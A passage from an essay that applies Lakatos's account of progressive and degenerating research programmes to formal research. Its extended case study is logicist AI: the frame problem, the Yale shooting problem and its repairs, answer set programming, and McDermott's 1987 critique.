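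The limit may not reduce the flow by much. The blogger telescoper (2026), who writes about astronomy and open publishing, pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October. One month cannot show whether the limit works, since there might have been even more submissions without it. A limit on numbers also doesn't distinguish useful papers from useless ones. A year earlier, arXiv began relying on outside peer review to filter review articles and position papers in computer science, as The Decoder explains. That leaves the decision to referees who also have trouble judging relevance.

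A hard theorem used to be evidence that its author had skill and had worked for months. If a machine can find the proof in an afternoon, the theorem is much weaker evidence of either. Software can also increasingly check whether proofs are valid, so referees could spend their time on relevance. But if the number of papers doubles while the number of referees stays the same, each paper gets half as much attention, and hurried referees will rely even more on appearances. Romer's comparison with used cars becomes more worrying in that case, because adding impressive mathematics to a weak paper takes almost no effort.

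Avasthi objects that arXiv's limit ties the pace of published science to volunteers' available time. A scientist with AI tools can now get from one question to the next in days instead of months, and Avasthi regards the results as human science because people still choose the questions. The objection has some force, since the limit also holds back productive researchers. Faster research also makes the choice of questions more important, because a poor choice can now lead to far more papers.

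In the earlier comparison, problem A was far more relevant than problem B (0.5 against 0.02) but much harder to solve. If AI raises the chance of solving each problem to 0.9, an attempt on A is worth 0.45 and an attempt on B only 0.018. A researcher can then no longer justify choosing B by saying that A is too hard.

Suppose instead that AI helps only with neat problems like B, and cuts the effort of each attempt to a tenth. With the effort of one attempt on A, still worth 0.025, a researcher can make ten attempts on different problems like B, worth 0.016 each or 0.16 in total. Researchers then do better to move to problems like B, at least until the useful ones run out, and the field will fill with theorems of which only about one in fifty helps. Whether AI helps with A or only with problems like B depends partly on whether anyone can state A precisely enough for a machine to work on it.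 Deconfusion aims to produce such a statement, but it may take years and yield few theorems that would impress a referee.

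## Lakatos's test for progressive and degenerating research

If theorems become easier to prove, the number a field produces will be an even poorer guide to its progress. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, looked instead at how a field changes its theories over time, especially when a prediction fails. He designed his test for the natural sciences, so it needs some changes before it can apply to theorems.

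### Core, belt and heuristic

Karl Popper argued that scientists should state in advance what would refute a theory, and give it up if that happens. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, replied that every theory conflicts with some known facts from the start, and that good scientists often keep it anyway. He therefore judged research programmes, which are series of theories that share a protected core while their other assumptions change.

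The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. On their own these laws predict nothing about the night sky. An astronomer also needs assumptions about the masses and positions of the planets, the way telescopes work and much else. Lakatos called these assumptions the protective belt. If a planet strays from its predicted path, it follows only that some law or assumption is false, and Newtonians change the belt rather than the laws. In an example Lakatos invented, they suggest that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one, and calculate where to look for it. When no telescope finds it, they suggest that a cloud of dust is hiding it, and send a satellite to detect the dust. He thought this was good science, because each suggestion gave astronomers something new to look for.

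The positive heuristic is a programme's plan for improving its models. Newton began with a single point-like planet moving round a fixed sun. This contradicted his third law, by which the planet must also pull the sun, so he had both move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, and eventually included the planets' pull on one another. According to Lakatos, no observation prompted the early changes. Newton knew that his first models were false and roughly how he would replace them. An unrealistic model is therefore not a sign of trouble if its makers have a plan for removing the idealizations, but the mathematician who gave the clinic infinitely many doctors had no plan for getting back to three.

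### Progress, failure and rewording

A change is theoretically progressive if the new theory predicts something that the old one did not. Lakatos measured a theory's content by the possible observations it rules out. A change is empirically progressive if some of the new predictions also come true. Lakatos wanted every change to add content but accepted that the new predictions might succeed only now and then. A programme degenerates if its changes add no new predictions, or if the new predictions keep failing.

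Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) exaggerated when he said that Edmond Halley had used Newton's theory to calculate the return to the minute, seventy-two years ahead. Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths, and he predicted a return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut later calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and his date for its closest approach to the sun was about a month out. The prediction was still a remarkable success, because under Kepler's rival theory, comets moved in straight lines and never came back.

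A theory can also make new predictions that turn out to be false. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average when light interacts with matter. If so, an electron struck by an X-ray need not recoil at the moment the X-ray scatters. Experiments in 1925 showed that the two happen together. Lakatos cites this theory in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* as one that had plenty of new content, all of which experiments refuted.

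Lakatos's example of degeneration was the followers of René Descartes, who held that things move only when something pushes them. After Newton, some of them tried to save this core by redescribing gravity as the effect of hidden pushes. For example, a fluid that pressed each planet inwards with exactly the force Newton's law requires would leave astronomers calculating the same orbits as before. Lakatos called this kind of reduction "a mere linguistic exercise", though he would have welcomed a fluid that led to a new discovery. Tao's imaginary field does something similar when it keeps recasting old results in more technical frameworks.

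### How long to wait, and what counts as new

Lakatos set no limit on how long a programme may go without a success. His friend Paul Feyerabend asked "why not wait a bit longer?" and concluded that the test never requires anyone to abandon a programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) presents the objection as a dilemma: if funders cut off every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered, but if they don't, calling a programme degenerating seems to make no difference. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists, who could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought this hardly differed from allowing anything. Lakatos died in 1974, and in his surviving letters to Feyerabend he threatens to demolish him but gives no counterargument.

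Despite this objection, a verdict of degeneration can help anyone with a deadline decide what to do, even though it does not dictate the decision. The deadline supplies the time limit that Lakatos left out. But the verdict is useful only if a programme's record is some guide to its future, which Lakatos did not prove. He urged Popper to assume that success in tests is a sign of truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lakatos's own method needs a similar assumption.

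It is also hard to say which predictions count as novel. At first Lakatos required a fact that nobody knew and no rival theory predicted. This excluded one of the great successes of Einstein's theory of gravity, its explanation of a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century, which had puzzled astronomers for decades. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed that a known fact should count if the programme's core was not devised to explain it. Lakatos accepted this, and they argued that Mercury now qualified. But Einstein had written in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit, so it is unclear whether even this example passes a test based on the theorist's purpose. It is easier to ask whether anyone used the fact to build or adjust the theory. Einstein's equations had no adjustable number that he could set to produce the 43 arcseconds, so Mercury's orbit was a real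 test of the theory even though he had hoped to explain it.

Some programmes have recovered after long stagnation. In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. But chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. Prout's supporters blamed impurities and kept purifying their samples. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of different weights can behave identically in chemical reactions. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and a quarter close to 37, which averages 35.5. Prout's supporters had been right that their chlorine was a mixture, but no chemical method could have separated it. The solution came from physicists working on something else.

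Lakatos's own circle made an embarrassing mistake of this kind. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of differences in IQ between groups were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that scores had risen steeply from one generation to the next within the same populations, which heredity could not explain. Such reversals are a good reason to treat any verdict as provisional, but like the success stories about abstract mathematics, they do not show how often verdicts are reversed.

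### Branahl's stagnant programmes

Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category, for programmes that have stopped making empirical progress through no fault of their own. A stagnant programme meets four criteria:

- It has gone so long without empirical success that its own researchers regard this as a crisis. The length of time varies between disciplines.
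- No rival programme is doing better.
- The obstacle is external, such as the cost of an experiment or the limits of human ability. False predictions, faulty methods and badly posed problems do not qualify.
- The questions are important enough for people to go on putting serious effort into them.

Branahl's main examples come from fundamental physics. Present particle colliders reach energies of roughly 10⁴ GeV, while some proposed particles would appear only near 10¹⁵ GeV. On a very generous estimate, a new kind of accelerator might reach 10⁷ GeV, still 100 million times too low. The theories that predict these particles may be correct, and Branahl thinks physicists have good reason to continue with them, or at least to pause work on them rather than abandon them.

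Johannes Kepler, by contrast, tried to explain the planets' distances from the sun by nesting regular solids inside one another until their proportions roughly matched. But the distances are an accident of how the solar system formed, so the solids could not have explained them, even with better instruments.

The category is useful because it makes people ask why a programme has had no success. But some of its criteria are too easy to meet. Branahl treats funding and large numbers of active researchers as signs of value, but a field can attract both by rewarding difficult work that helps nobody. A young field may lack rivals only because few people have tried its problem. The classification therefore depends largely on whether the obstacle really is external. Researchers who study machines that nobody has built can point to such an obstacle only until somebody builds the machines.

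### What can replace a prediction

Lakatos also judged a formal programme, Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build an inductive logic that would measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he looked at where the programme's problems came from, since he could not fault philosophy and mathematics for predicting no new facts. Carnap's attempts to solve the original problem raised smaller ones, whose solutions raised smaller ones still. He solved many of these, so the programme seemed busy and successful, but it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos did not object to changing the problem if the new one was more important, but he described the extreme case, where one solves "no other problems but those which one has oneself created", as degenerating.

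Carnap's work on urns had some use. One of his rules estimates the chance that the next ball is red as (r + λ/k)/(n + λ), where r of the n balls drawn so far were red, k is the number of colours, and λ controls how slowly the estimate responds to evidence. Programmers use the same formula to estimate how often a word appears in spam. But Pierre-Simon Laplace had published a special case in the eighteenth century, and the formula does not measure how well observations of an eclipse support general relativity.

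A prediction is a good external check because it can turn out to be false. Although a valid theorem cannot, the claim that it applies to something can be false, and there are at least three ways to test that claim.

The theorem may solve a problem that somebody else posed earlier. In the seventeenth century Pierre de Fermat claimed that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians later studied elliptic curves, which come from certain cubic equations, for other reasons. As *Mounting or Solving Open Problems* (2012) explains, a solution to Fermat's equation would produce a very peculiar elliptic curve. The cubic behind it has roots 0, aⁿ and −bⁿ. Multiplying the squares of the differences between these roots gives

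(aⁿ)² (bⁿ)² (aⁿ + bⁿ)² = (abc)²ⁿ,

a suspiciously high power of a whole number. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed the proof that no such curve exists. Nobody could have chosen Fermat's problem to flatter the theory, because Fermat posed it first. *Argumentation and the Mathematical Process* includes a similar standard among mathematicians' informal judgments, namely whether one theory gives short or simple proofs of results in another area.

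Turing's theory of computation, which Altair gives as a precedent for agent foundations, also passes the test. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical method of deciding whether a logical formula is valid, and in 1936 Turing proved that no such method exists. But if a field began with a practical problem, the question should come from someone who has that problem.

A formal theory can also predict the behaviour of a system that was not used to build it. Suppose the mathematician measures arrivals and consultations while the clinic has three doctors. The textbook model then predicts that a fourth doctor would cut the share of patients who have to wait from 70 per cent to 32 per cent. The manager can test this by hiring a fourth doctor for a month and counting the patients who wait. The prediction may well fail because some patients arrive together on the bus, so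 this is a real test of the model. By Lakatos's standard, a correct prediction would still count little in the model's favour if a simple simulation had already given the manager the same figure.

Finally, a theorem may rule out a design that someone would otherwise have built, which fits Lakatos's idea that a theory's content is what it forbids. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved such a theorem about computers that must agree on a decision, such as whether a payment went through. If messages may take any length of time and one computer may crash, no program without random choices can guarantee both that the computers agree and that they eventually decide. Engineers can therefore stop looking for such a program and either introduce randomness or make assumptions about how long messages take. Löb's theorem also rules out a design, an agent that approves its own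 copy by a general proof, but perhaps nobody would have built that agent.

### Four questions for a formal programme

| Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has it solved a problem that outsiders posed before they saw the result? | Turing settled a question that Hilbert and Ackermann had published eight years earlier. | It solved a puzzle that arose from its own previous theorem. |
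| Has it correctly predicted the behaviour of a system that nobody used to build it? | A model fitted to three doctors gave the right share of waiting patients with four. | The model reproduces the waiting times that its makers used to adjust it. |
| Has it ruled out a design that someone would otherwise have built? | Engineers gave up a kind of program they wanted, and know which assumption to change. | It excludes only machines that nobody planned to build. |
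| If it has done none of these, what external obstacle is in the way, and what do its researchers expect once the obstacle is gone? | They name the missing machine or experiment and publish what they expect it to show. | They reply that the theory needs more development, as they did five years ago. |

A single success shows that the theory applies to something outside itself. If researchers justify their work by its motivating problem, the success should also be relevant to that problem. Lakatos appraised a series of theories, so people should ask these questions again every few years and keep the old answers for comparison. A programme that once predicted new systems and now only explains its earlier failures is degenerating, even if its theorems are getting harder.

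Deconfusion will often fail the questions about solved problems, predictions and designs at first, because its purpose is to make such results possible. Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently and thought they might need decades. The question about obstacles allows for that delay, but researchers must commit to an answer before they have the evidence.

### Looser versions in writing about AI

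Writers on AI have tended to borrow the general idea of a fruitful programme without the parts that make it a test. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a short post for alignment researchers, uses Kuhn's word "paradigm" and does not mention Lakatos. It describes a conversation with Wentworth about natural abstractions, the idea that many different minds will form the same concepts. Wentworth did not consider this a good paradigm yet, but thought it likely to lead to a better one, and guessed that the right one was perhaps three paradigms away. The post suggests asking both whether people can make progress on a line of research now and whether it will open up others that lead to better paradigms.

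That is a reasonable question about a programme's heuristic, but Carnap could have answered it encouragingly, since each of his problems led to several more. The question includes no equivalent of the comet's return. One commenter came closer to providing one, arguing that people rarely agree on which concepts are right but have to concede something when somebody solves a problem they all recognize. Another proposed asking whether a line of research depends on its assumptions being right or gains much of its value from discovering where they are wrong.

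The word "degenerating" is just as easy to use loosely. A critic might apply it to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence because people keep changing the definition, though a new definition may correct a bad one. To use Lakatos's test, the critic would have to identify a core that the researchers share, list what each version of their theory predicted, and check whether those predictions came true.

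## How logic-based AI separated from working programs

Logicist AI is the programme of writing down commonsense knowledge in formal logic and treating reasoning mainly as deduction from it. It began as a plan for building machines that could reason about everyday life. Thirty years later, many of its researchers were working on a three-step story in which a man is shot, because their logics could not prove that he died.

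### McCarthy's advice taker and Hayes's manifesto

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed logic-based AI at a conference in Teddington, England, in 1958. He described an "advice taker", a program that would store facts as sentences in a formal language and deduce from them what to do. One of his early examples was working out how to get to the airport. A user could improve the program's behaviour just by telling it something, without needing to know how it worked.

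In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1987) still defended this aim. Many programs can use a fact written as a sentence, while a fact that exists only as program code usually serves one. The person who supplies the sentence need not know what any program will do with it. McCarthy called the existing ways of teaching computers "education by brain surgery", but he admitted that a store of general facts for any program to use was still only a goal.

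Cordell Green's early attempt to solve problems with a general theorem prover, in 1969, had already gone badly. Programs of this kind tended to generate many useless conclusions before reaching the one they needed. According to McCarthy, that experience led to more restricted uses of logic such as STRIPS (1971), a planner for the robot Shakey. STRIPS gave each action a list of facts to add and a list to delete, and left the rest of its description of the world unchanged.

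Patrick Hayes thought the pressure to produce a working program was itself a problem. His *Naive Physics Manifesto* (1978) proposed a formal theory of what ordinary people know about the physical world, covering the whole range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail, within one framework and with many facts for each concept. He wanted nobody to write a program that used the theory until it was largely complete. He feared that the compromises needed to make a program run in reasonable time would spoil the description, and that a working program would make it "perilously easy" to believe its description was correct.

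The idea was attractive, and compilers offer a good precedent. A formal definition of a programming language specifies what a compiler should do but not how, and anyone writing a compiler can use it. A theory of liquids might similarly specify what any reasoning program ought to conclude about a spilt cup of tea. But by putting off the programs, Hayes also put off the most obvious external check. Until the programs were written, theorists could only check whether the axioms they had chosen implied the conclusions they had also chosen.

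Hayes wanted a committee to divide the work into clusters of concepts, such as liquids, support and shape, and to meet now and then to fit the parts together, but the committee never met. Many people admired the manifesto, but hardly anyone did the work it proposed, and most later work on physical reasoning concerned algorithms and specialized applications.

### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes had identified a more basic difficulty in 1969, the frame problem, which is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two axioms, that painting an object gives it a new colour and that moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, the axioms imply that the object is in the garden but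 not that it is blue, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

A frame axiom states that an action leaves a property unchanged, for example that moving an object does not change its colour. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a theory with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 500 properties, that is nearly 50,000.

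It would be much better to have a single general rule that facts persist unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule because it is monotonic, which means that adding axioms never removes a conclusion. If someone later adds that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour, the earlier conclusion that the colour stays the same has to be withdrawn. A non-monotonic logic allows this. McCarthy's everyday example was a person who learns that a friend owns a car and decides to ask for a ride, then learns that the car is in the garage for repairs.

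Much of the idea of nonmonotonic reasoning came from running programs. *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Sandewall, 2006) describes Lisp A, a program Sandewall wrote in 1967. It had an "unless" operator for exceptions and recorded the reasons for each conclusion so that it could retract the conclusion if the reasons failed. In 1972 Alain Colmerauer gave the programming language Prolog a similar device, negation as failure, to deal with problems in a program that handled ordinary language. Prolog treats "not p" as true if it tries to prove p and fails. At MIT, work on circuit-analysis programs that had to revise their assumptions led Jon Doyle to build a "truth maintenance system", which tracked which conclusions still had support.

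The connection with programs then weakened. In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue that established non-monotonic reasoning as a subject. By Sandewall's account, only the article by Drew McDermott and Doyle discussed in any depth how its logic related to software. The approaches that lasted were Raymond Reiter's default logic, presented in a highly theoretical paper, and McCarthy's circumscription, which rested on a few very simple examples. Sandewall suggests that McDermott and Doyle's approach lost ground partly because their logic kept changing and partly because truth maintenance was too demanding for the computers of the time.

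### Load, wait, shoot

Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, noticed that few people had checked whether the new logics gave the right answers. Logicians were studying technical details, while people with practical problems used default rules informally and hoped the logic would support them. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), they tried the logics on a short story. A man, whom later papers call Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits and shoots him.

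Let S₀ be the situation at the start, and let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. Write T(f, s) for "fact f holds in situation s", RESULT(e, s) for the situation after event e happens in s, and AB(f, e, s) for "e is abnormal in s with respect to f", meaning roughly that it stops f from being true. The story needs four axioms:

1. T(alive, S₀). Fred is alive at the start.
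2. T(loaded, RESULT(load, s)) for every s. Loading always leaves the gun loaded.
3. If T(loaded, s), then AB(alive, shoot, s) and T(dead, RESULT(shoot, s)). Shooting with a loaded gun kills Fred, which is an exception to the persistence of life.
4. If T(f, s) and not AB(f, e, s), then T(f, RESULT(e, s)). Facts persist through normal events.

No axiom mentions waiting, so Hanks and McDermott expected everything to stay the same during a wait. But the axioms do not state that anything is normal. Circumscription is supposed to supply that assumption by considering only minimal models. A model is a complete description of how things could be that satisfies the axioms, and it is minimal if no other model lacks some of its abnormalities without adding new ones. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

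One minimal model is the intended one. It results from working forward from S₀ and assuming at each step that nothing abnormal happens unless an axiom requires it. Fred survives the loading, and the gun stays loaded during the wait. The shot then kills Fred, which is the one abnormality that Axiom 3 requires.

We find the other by working backward, assuming first that the shot is normal, so Fred survives it. By axiom 3 the gun cannot have been loaded in S₂, but by axiom 2 it was loaded in S₁. It must therefore have become unloaded during the wait, which is an abnormality under axiom 4.

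| | Intended model | Empty-gun model |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| S₁, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Abnormality in the story | The shot ends Fred's life | The wait unloads the gun |

Every model has at least one abnormality, because either the gun stays loaded and the shot is abnormal, or the gun abnormally becomes unloaded first. The two models have different abnormalities, so neither set contains the other and both models are minimal. Counting abnormalities would not help either, since each model has one. People prefer the intended model because a bullet explains Fred's death and nothing explains the empty gun, but circumscription treats both as exceptions to persistence. It therefore implies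 only that Fred is alive or dead in S₃.

Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own non-monotonic logic. They found them again when they replaced the notation for situations with a different formal treatment of time. Their work won a best-paper award from the journal that had published the special issue, according to a review of the longer version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

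### Repairs and further counterexamples

Hanks and McDermott discussed two repairs in the same paper. Yoav Shoham proposed choosing the models in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, since the shot comes after the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a user could choose to minimize earlier abnormalities first.

The preference for late changes fails on other stories. In 1986 Henry Kautz described someone who parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. The preference implies that the car was stolen just before the owner came back, though it could have been stolen at any time that day. Hanks and McDermott had seen a related weakness. If several years passed between loading the gun and firing it, one could reasonably suppose that the gun was no longer loaded.

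Lifschitz tried another approach in 1987, which McCarthy's article reproduces. The axioms list what each action causes, for example that loading causes the gun to be loaded and that shooting causes Fred to die. A fact changes only if a successful action causes the change, and the logic minimizes causes instead of abnormal events. The list gives no effects for waiting, so the gun stays loaded. A cause in the list applies at all times, so the logic can no longer avoid an exception in S₂ by accepting one in S₁. McCarthy liked this solution but wondered whether a large body of common sense would produce "other unpleasant surprises". One difficulty is that the axioms must also list indirect effects. If Fred's death ends his friendships, the list must include this for shooting and for every other way of dying.

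Paul Morris's repair, also from 1987, was an old idea. In a 1972 article, Sandewall had proposed the rule that a fact still holds after an action unless one can prove that the action ends it. When Reiter discussed this proposal in 1980, he changed it to say that a fact still holds if it is consistent to suppose so. The new version was a normal default, a type of rule for which Reiter had proved several useful theorems, and Sandewall suspects that this is why Reiter preferred it. Morris argued that normal defaults caused the shooting anomaly, and he went back to what was essentially the 1972 rule. If Sandewall is right about Reiter's motive, this is an example of the streetlight effect, because Reiter stated the problem to suit the theorems he already had.

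Morris's rule works because it permits only forward inference. The gun is loaded in S₁, and nobody can prove that waiting unloads it, so it is still loaded in S₂ and Fred dies. We can't use the rule to conclude that the shot is normal, so we can't reason backward from that to an empty gun.

Sandewall writes that Hanks and McDermott tested Reiter's version of the rule. Lifschitz disagrees in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, and Hanks and McDermott's paper supports him, since the default they used assumes that events are normal. But Reiter's version would also have failed if the axiom about shooting remained an ordinary implication. One could consistently suppose that Fred is still alive in S₃ and again infer from the implication that the gun was empty. To prevent this inference, the effect of shooting must also be written as a one-way rule.

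Other researchers avoided non-monotonic logic. Their "explanation closure" axioms list everything that could have changed a fact. For instance, a loaded gun becomes unloaded only if someone fires or unloads it. Ordinary deduction then shows that the gun is still loaded after the wait. The method is simple, but it works best when the axioms state the effects of actions directly.

### Programs that failed and papers that prompted papers

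By 1989, researchers usually wrote new papers mainly in response to earlier ones. Baker and Ginsberg opened *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, published that year, by remarking on the flurry of responses to the shooting problem and how hard it was to imagine what another could contribute. They went on to propose a further response, based on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose.

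| Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| STRIPS, 1971 | Theorem provers that produced too many useless conclusions |
| Negation as failure in Prolog, 1972 | Problems in a program that handled ordinary language |
| Truth maintenance, from 1976 | Circuit-analysis programs that had to revise their assumptions |
| Preference for late changes, 1986 | The shooting problem |
| Lifschitz's causes and Morris's rule, 1987 | The shooting problem |
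| Baker and Ginsberg's method, 1989 | The shooting problem and a puzzle about blocks |

The shooting problem was a good test in that the correct answer was already known, the logics gave a different one, and a robot that plans ahead does need to know which facts persist. But the test was so small that almost anyone could adjust a logic to pass it. Hanks and McDermott made this objection to the repairs straight away. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple, general addition to logic, but now each kind of problem needed its own complicated axiom to justify conclusions that everyone already accepted on other grounds. Hanks and McDermott called such axioms "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". In Lakatos's terms, a repair that only lets a logic conclude that Fred dies adds no new predictions. McDermott gave up on the whole approach in 1987.

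Larger tests were difficult. Lifschitz notes that in 1987 nobody had used Reiter's rule to describe a particular domain, and that researchers had no software for investigating it. They had to work by hand, which favoured small examples such as stories with three events. Eventually researchers could use the puzzle to judge a program instead of the reverse. In *Situated nonmonotonic temporal reasoning with BABY-SIT*, Tın and Akman demonstrated a new programming environment by having it solve the shooting problem.

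Some theorists did build larger systems. John Pollock's *Perceptual Reasoning* proposes solutions to the frame problem and two related problems, all of which he implemented in OSCAR, a general architecture for rational agents. McCarthy's side also had a reasonable argument for patience. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a set of notes from McCarthy's files, points out that geometry and the behaviour of computer programs became part of deductive mathematics only after years of slow foundational work, and predicts that everyday physics will take as long.

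### From Prolog to the Space Shuttle

The most successful later development came from a 1987 observation by Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux that Prolog rules with negation as failure correspond to Reiter's defaults. Prolog systems had therefore partially implemented default logic since before Reiter published it, but Lifschitz writes that no one had thought to use them that way.

Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz then developed a definition of "answer sets", the sets of conclusions that a collection of such rules supports. In this notation the persistence rule for the gun is

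loaded(t + 1) ← loaded(t), not ¬loaded(t + 1).

Under this rule, a gun that is loaded at one moment is loaded at the next unless there is a proof that it is not. The symbol ¬ means that something is false, while "not" means only that there is no proof of it. The effects of actions are also written as one-way rules, which do not allow reasoning backward from Fred's survival to an empty gun.

Programs called answer set solvers find these sets with methods adapted from satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to make a large logical formula true. Answer set solvers can handle rules that Prolog cannot. Given "p unless q" and "q unless p", Prolog runs out of memory, while an answer set solver reports that either p or q may hold.

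By 2001 engineers had a use for this. The Space Shuttle manoeuvred in orbit with its Reaction Control System, and a program called the RCS Advisor checked whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts had failed. The engineers could have handled the frame problem with explanation closure and an ordinary satisfiability solver. They chose the persistence rule because flipping a switch in the shuttle had many indirect effects through the wiring, and explanation closure did not extend easily to those. With the persistence rule, they could state that flipping a switch changes the switch, describe the wiring separately, and let a solver work out the indirect effects.

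This is good evidence that the research was not wasted, though the theory also depended on Prolog and satisfiability solvers, which others had developed for other purposes. The aim had also changed. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Lifschitz writes that answer set programming grew out of research on non-monotonic reasoning and is oriented towards difficult search problems. Answer set programming has since absorbed some of the older theory. In *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus in the General Theory* (2012), Lee and Palla translated two formal languages for describing actions into it, including the one in which Hanks and McDermott wrote their axioms.

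### Planners, ontologies and proof checkers

Other descendants of logicist work are in use. In 1998 McDermott and colleagues designed PDDL, a common language for a competition between planning programs, and it became a standard in the field. Users list each action's preconditions and effects. By convention, planners avoid the frame problem by assuming that everything else stays the same, much as STRIPS did.

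Description logics are languages for defining concepts, restricted so that programs can reason reliably about the definitions. If viral pneumonia is defined as pneumonia caused by a virus, a program can infer that it is both a pneumonia and a viral disease. Large medical vocabularies use description logics, which owe at least as much to earlier diagrams of related concepts as to McCarthy's programme. Engineers use satisfiability solvers and their extensions to check computer chips and software, but these tools came largely from outside the study of common sense.

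According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem, the technical problem is more or less solved, and AI researchers who do not represent the world in symbols do not deal with it in their daily work. Another entry, *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003, revised 2024), reports that formalization has succeeded on a smaller scale than McCarthy hoped, for example in robot planning and in systems of several communicating agents. Many researchers had expected non-monotonic logic to provide a general way of reasoning under uncertainty, but by the end of the 1980s probability was clearly better for many applications.

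Machines eventually acquired a great deal of common sense, mostly by learning from text rather than by being given logical axioms. A language model of 2025 or 2026 will readily answer that Fred dies, although nobody gave it an axiom about loaded guns and its developers did not have to solve the frame problem first.

In those years formal logic was most prominent in AI as a way of checking answers. Language models wrote mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and separate programs verified every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. In other systems, a model translated a scheduling or planning problem into logic and passed it to a solver. Proof checkers use monotonic logic, which suits mathematics because a proof has to cover every case. A plan for getting to the airport can't cover every case, and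 McCarthy originally wanted logic for plans of that kind.

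## McDermott's critique of his own field and the replies

Drew McDermott gave up on logicist AI in 1987 and published his reasons in *A Critique of Pure Reason*, an article in *Computational Intelligence*. He was attacking work he had helped create. He and Doyle had devised one of the first non-monotonic logics, and Reichgelt (1987), who reviewed the article before it appeared, listed him among the logicists along with McCarthy and Hayes. The journal invited comments from other researchers, some of whom thought McDermott had not gone far enough.

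### Why so much depended on deduction

McDermott began by reconstructing the logicist argument. Programs need a great deal of knowledge, and somebody has to represent it. Logicists assumed that researchers should "write down the knowledge that programs must have before we write the programs themselves", a line Bobrow and Stefik (1987) quote in *Searching Beyond Reason*. Formulas that no program uses yet still need a meaning, and logicists took it from Alfred Tarski's theory of truth, in which one specifies what each symbol refers to and then works out which sentences are true.

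That kind of meaning does not depend on any program, but it directly supports only deduction, in which the conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are true. The plan therefore works only if much of ordinary reasoning is deductive, or nearly so. McDermott had come to believe that not much of it is, and that this was why the logicists had made so little progress.

In one of McDermott's examples, someone sees an empty soda cup and infers that a person drank the soda. An axiom that drinking empties a cup does not support this inference, because it only allows deduction from the drinking to the empty cup. A theorist could add an axiom that lists every possible cause, such as drinking, pouring and spilling, but a program could then deduce only that at least one of them had happened. To pick the most likely cause, it would have to use a kind of reasoning other than deduction.

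If reasoning were mostly deduction, a theorist could test axioms on paper by checking whether the right conclusions follow from them, and Hayes would have lost little by putting off the programs. If it is not, what a reasoner should conclude about the cup depends on both the axioms and the procedure that uses them. Nobody can then test the axioms properly until someone has specified that procedure, which in practice means writing a program.

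### Six defences and McCarthy's answers

McDermott considered six defences of the logicist position and rejected them all. McCarthy read the article before it appeared and answered it point by point in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986).

The idealization defence treats deduction as a simplified model of thought. The defence fails if McDermott was right that ordinary reasoning is not even approximately deductive. McCarthy thought the defence was correct but added that someone still had to explain how people set up and maintain an idealization, which involves more than deduction.

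The vocabulary defence is that logicists are giving ordinary words technical senses. McCarthy agreed that this was useful, as long as nobody later relied on a word's everyday associations without adding them to the axioms. He also accepted, without elaborating, a defence called "the queen of the sciences", a traditional title for mathematics. A precise vocabulary is worth having, but a program can't work out from it alone which conclusion to draw about the soda cup.

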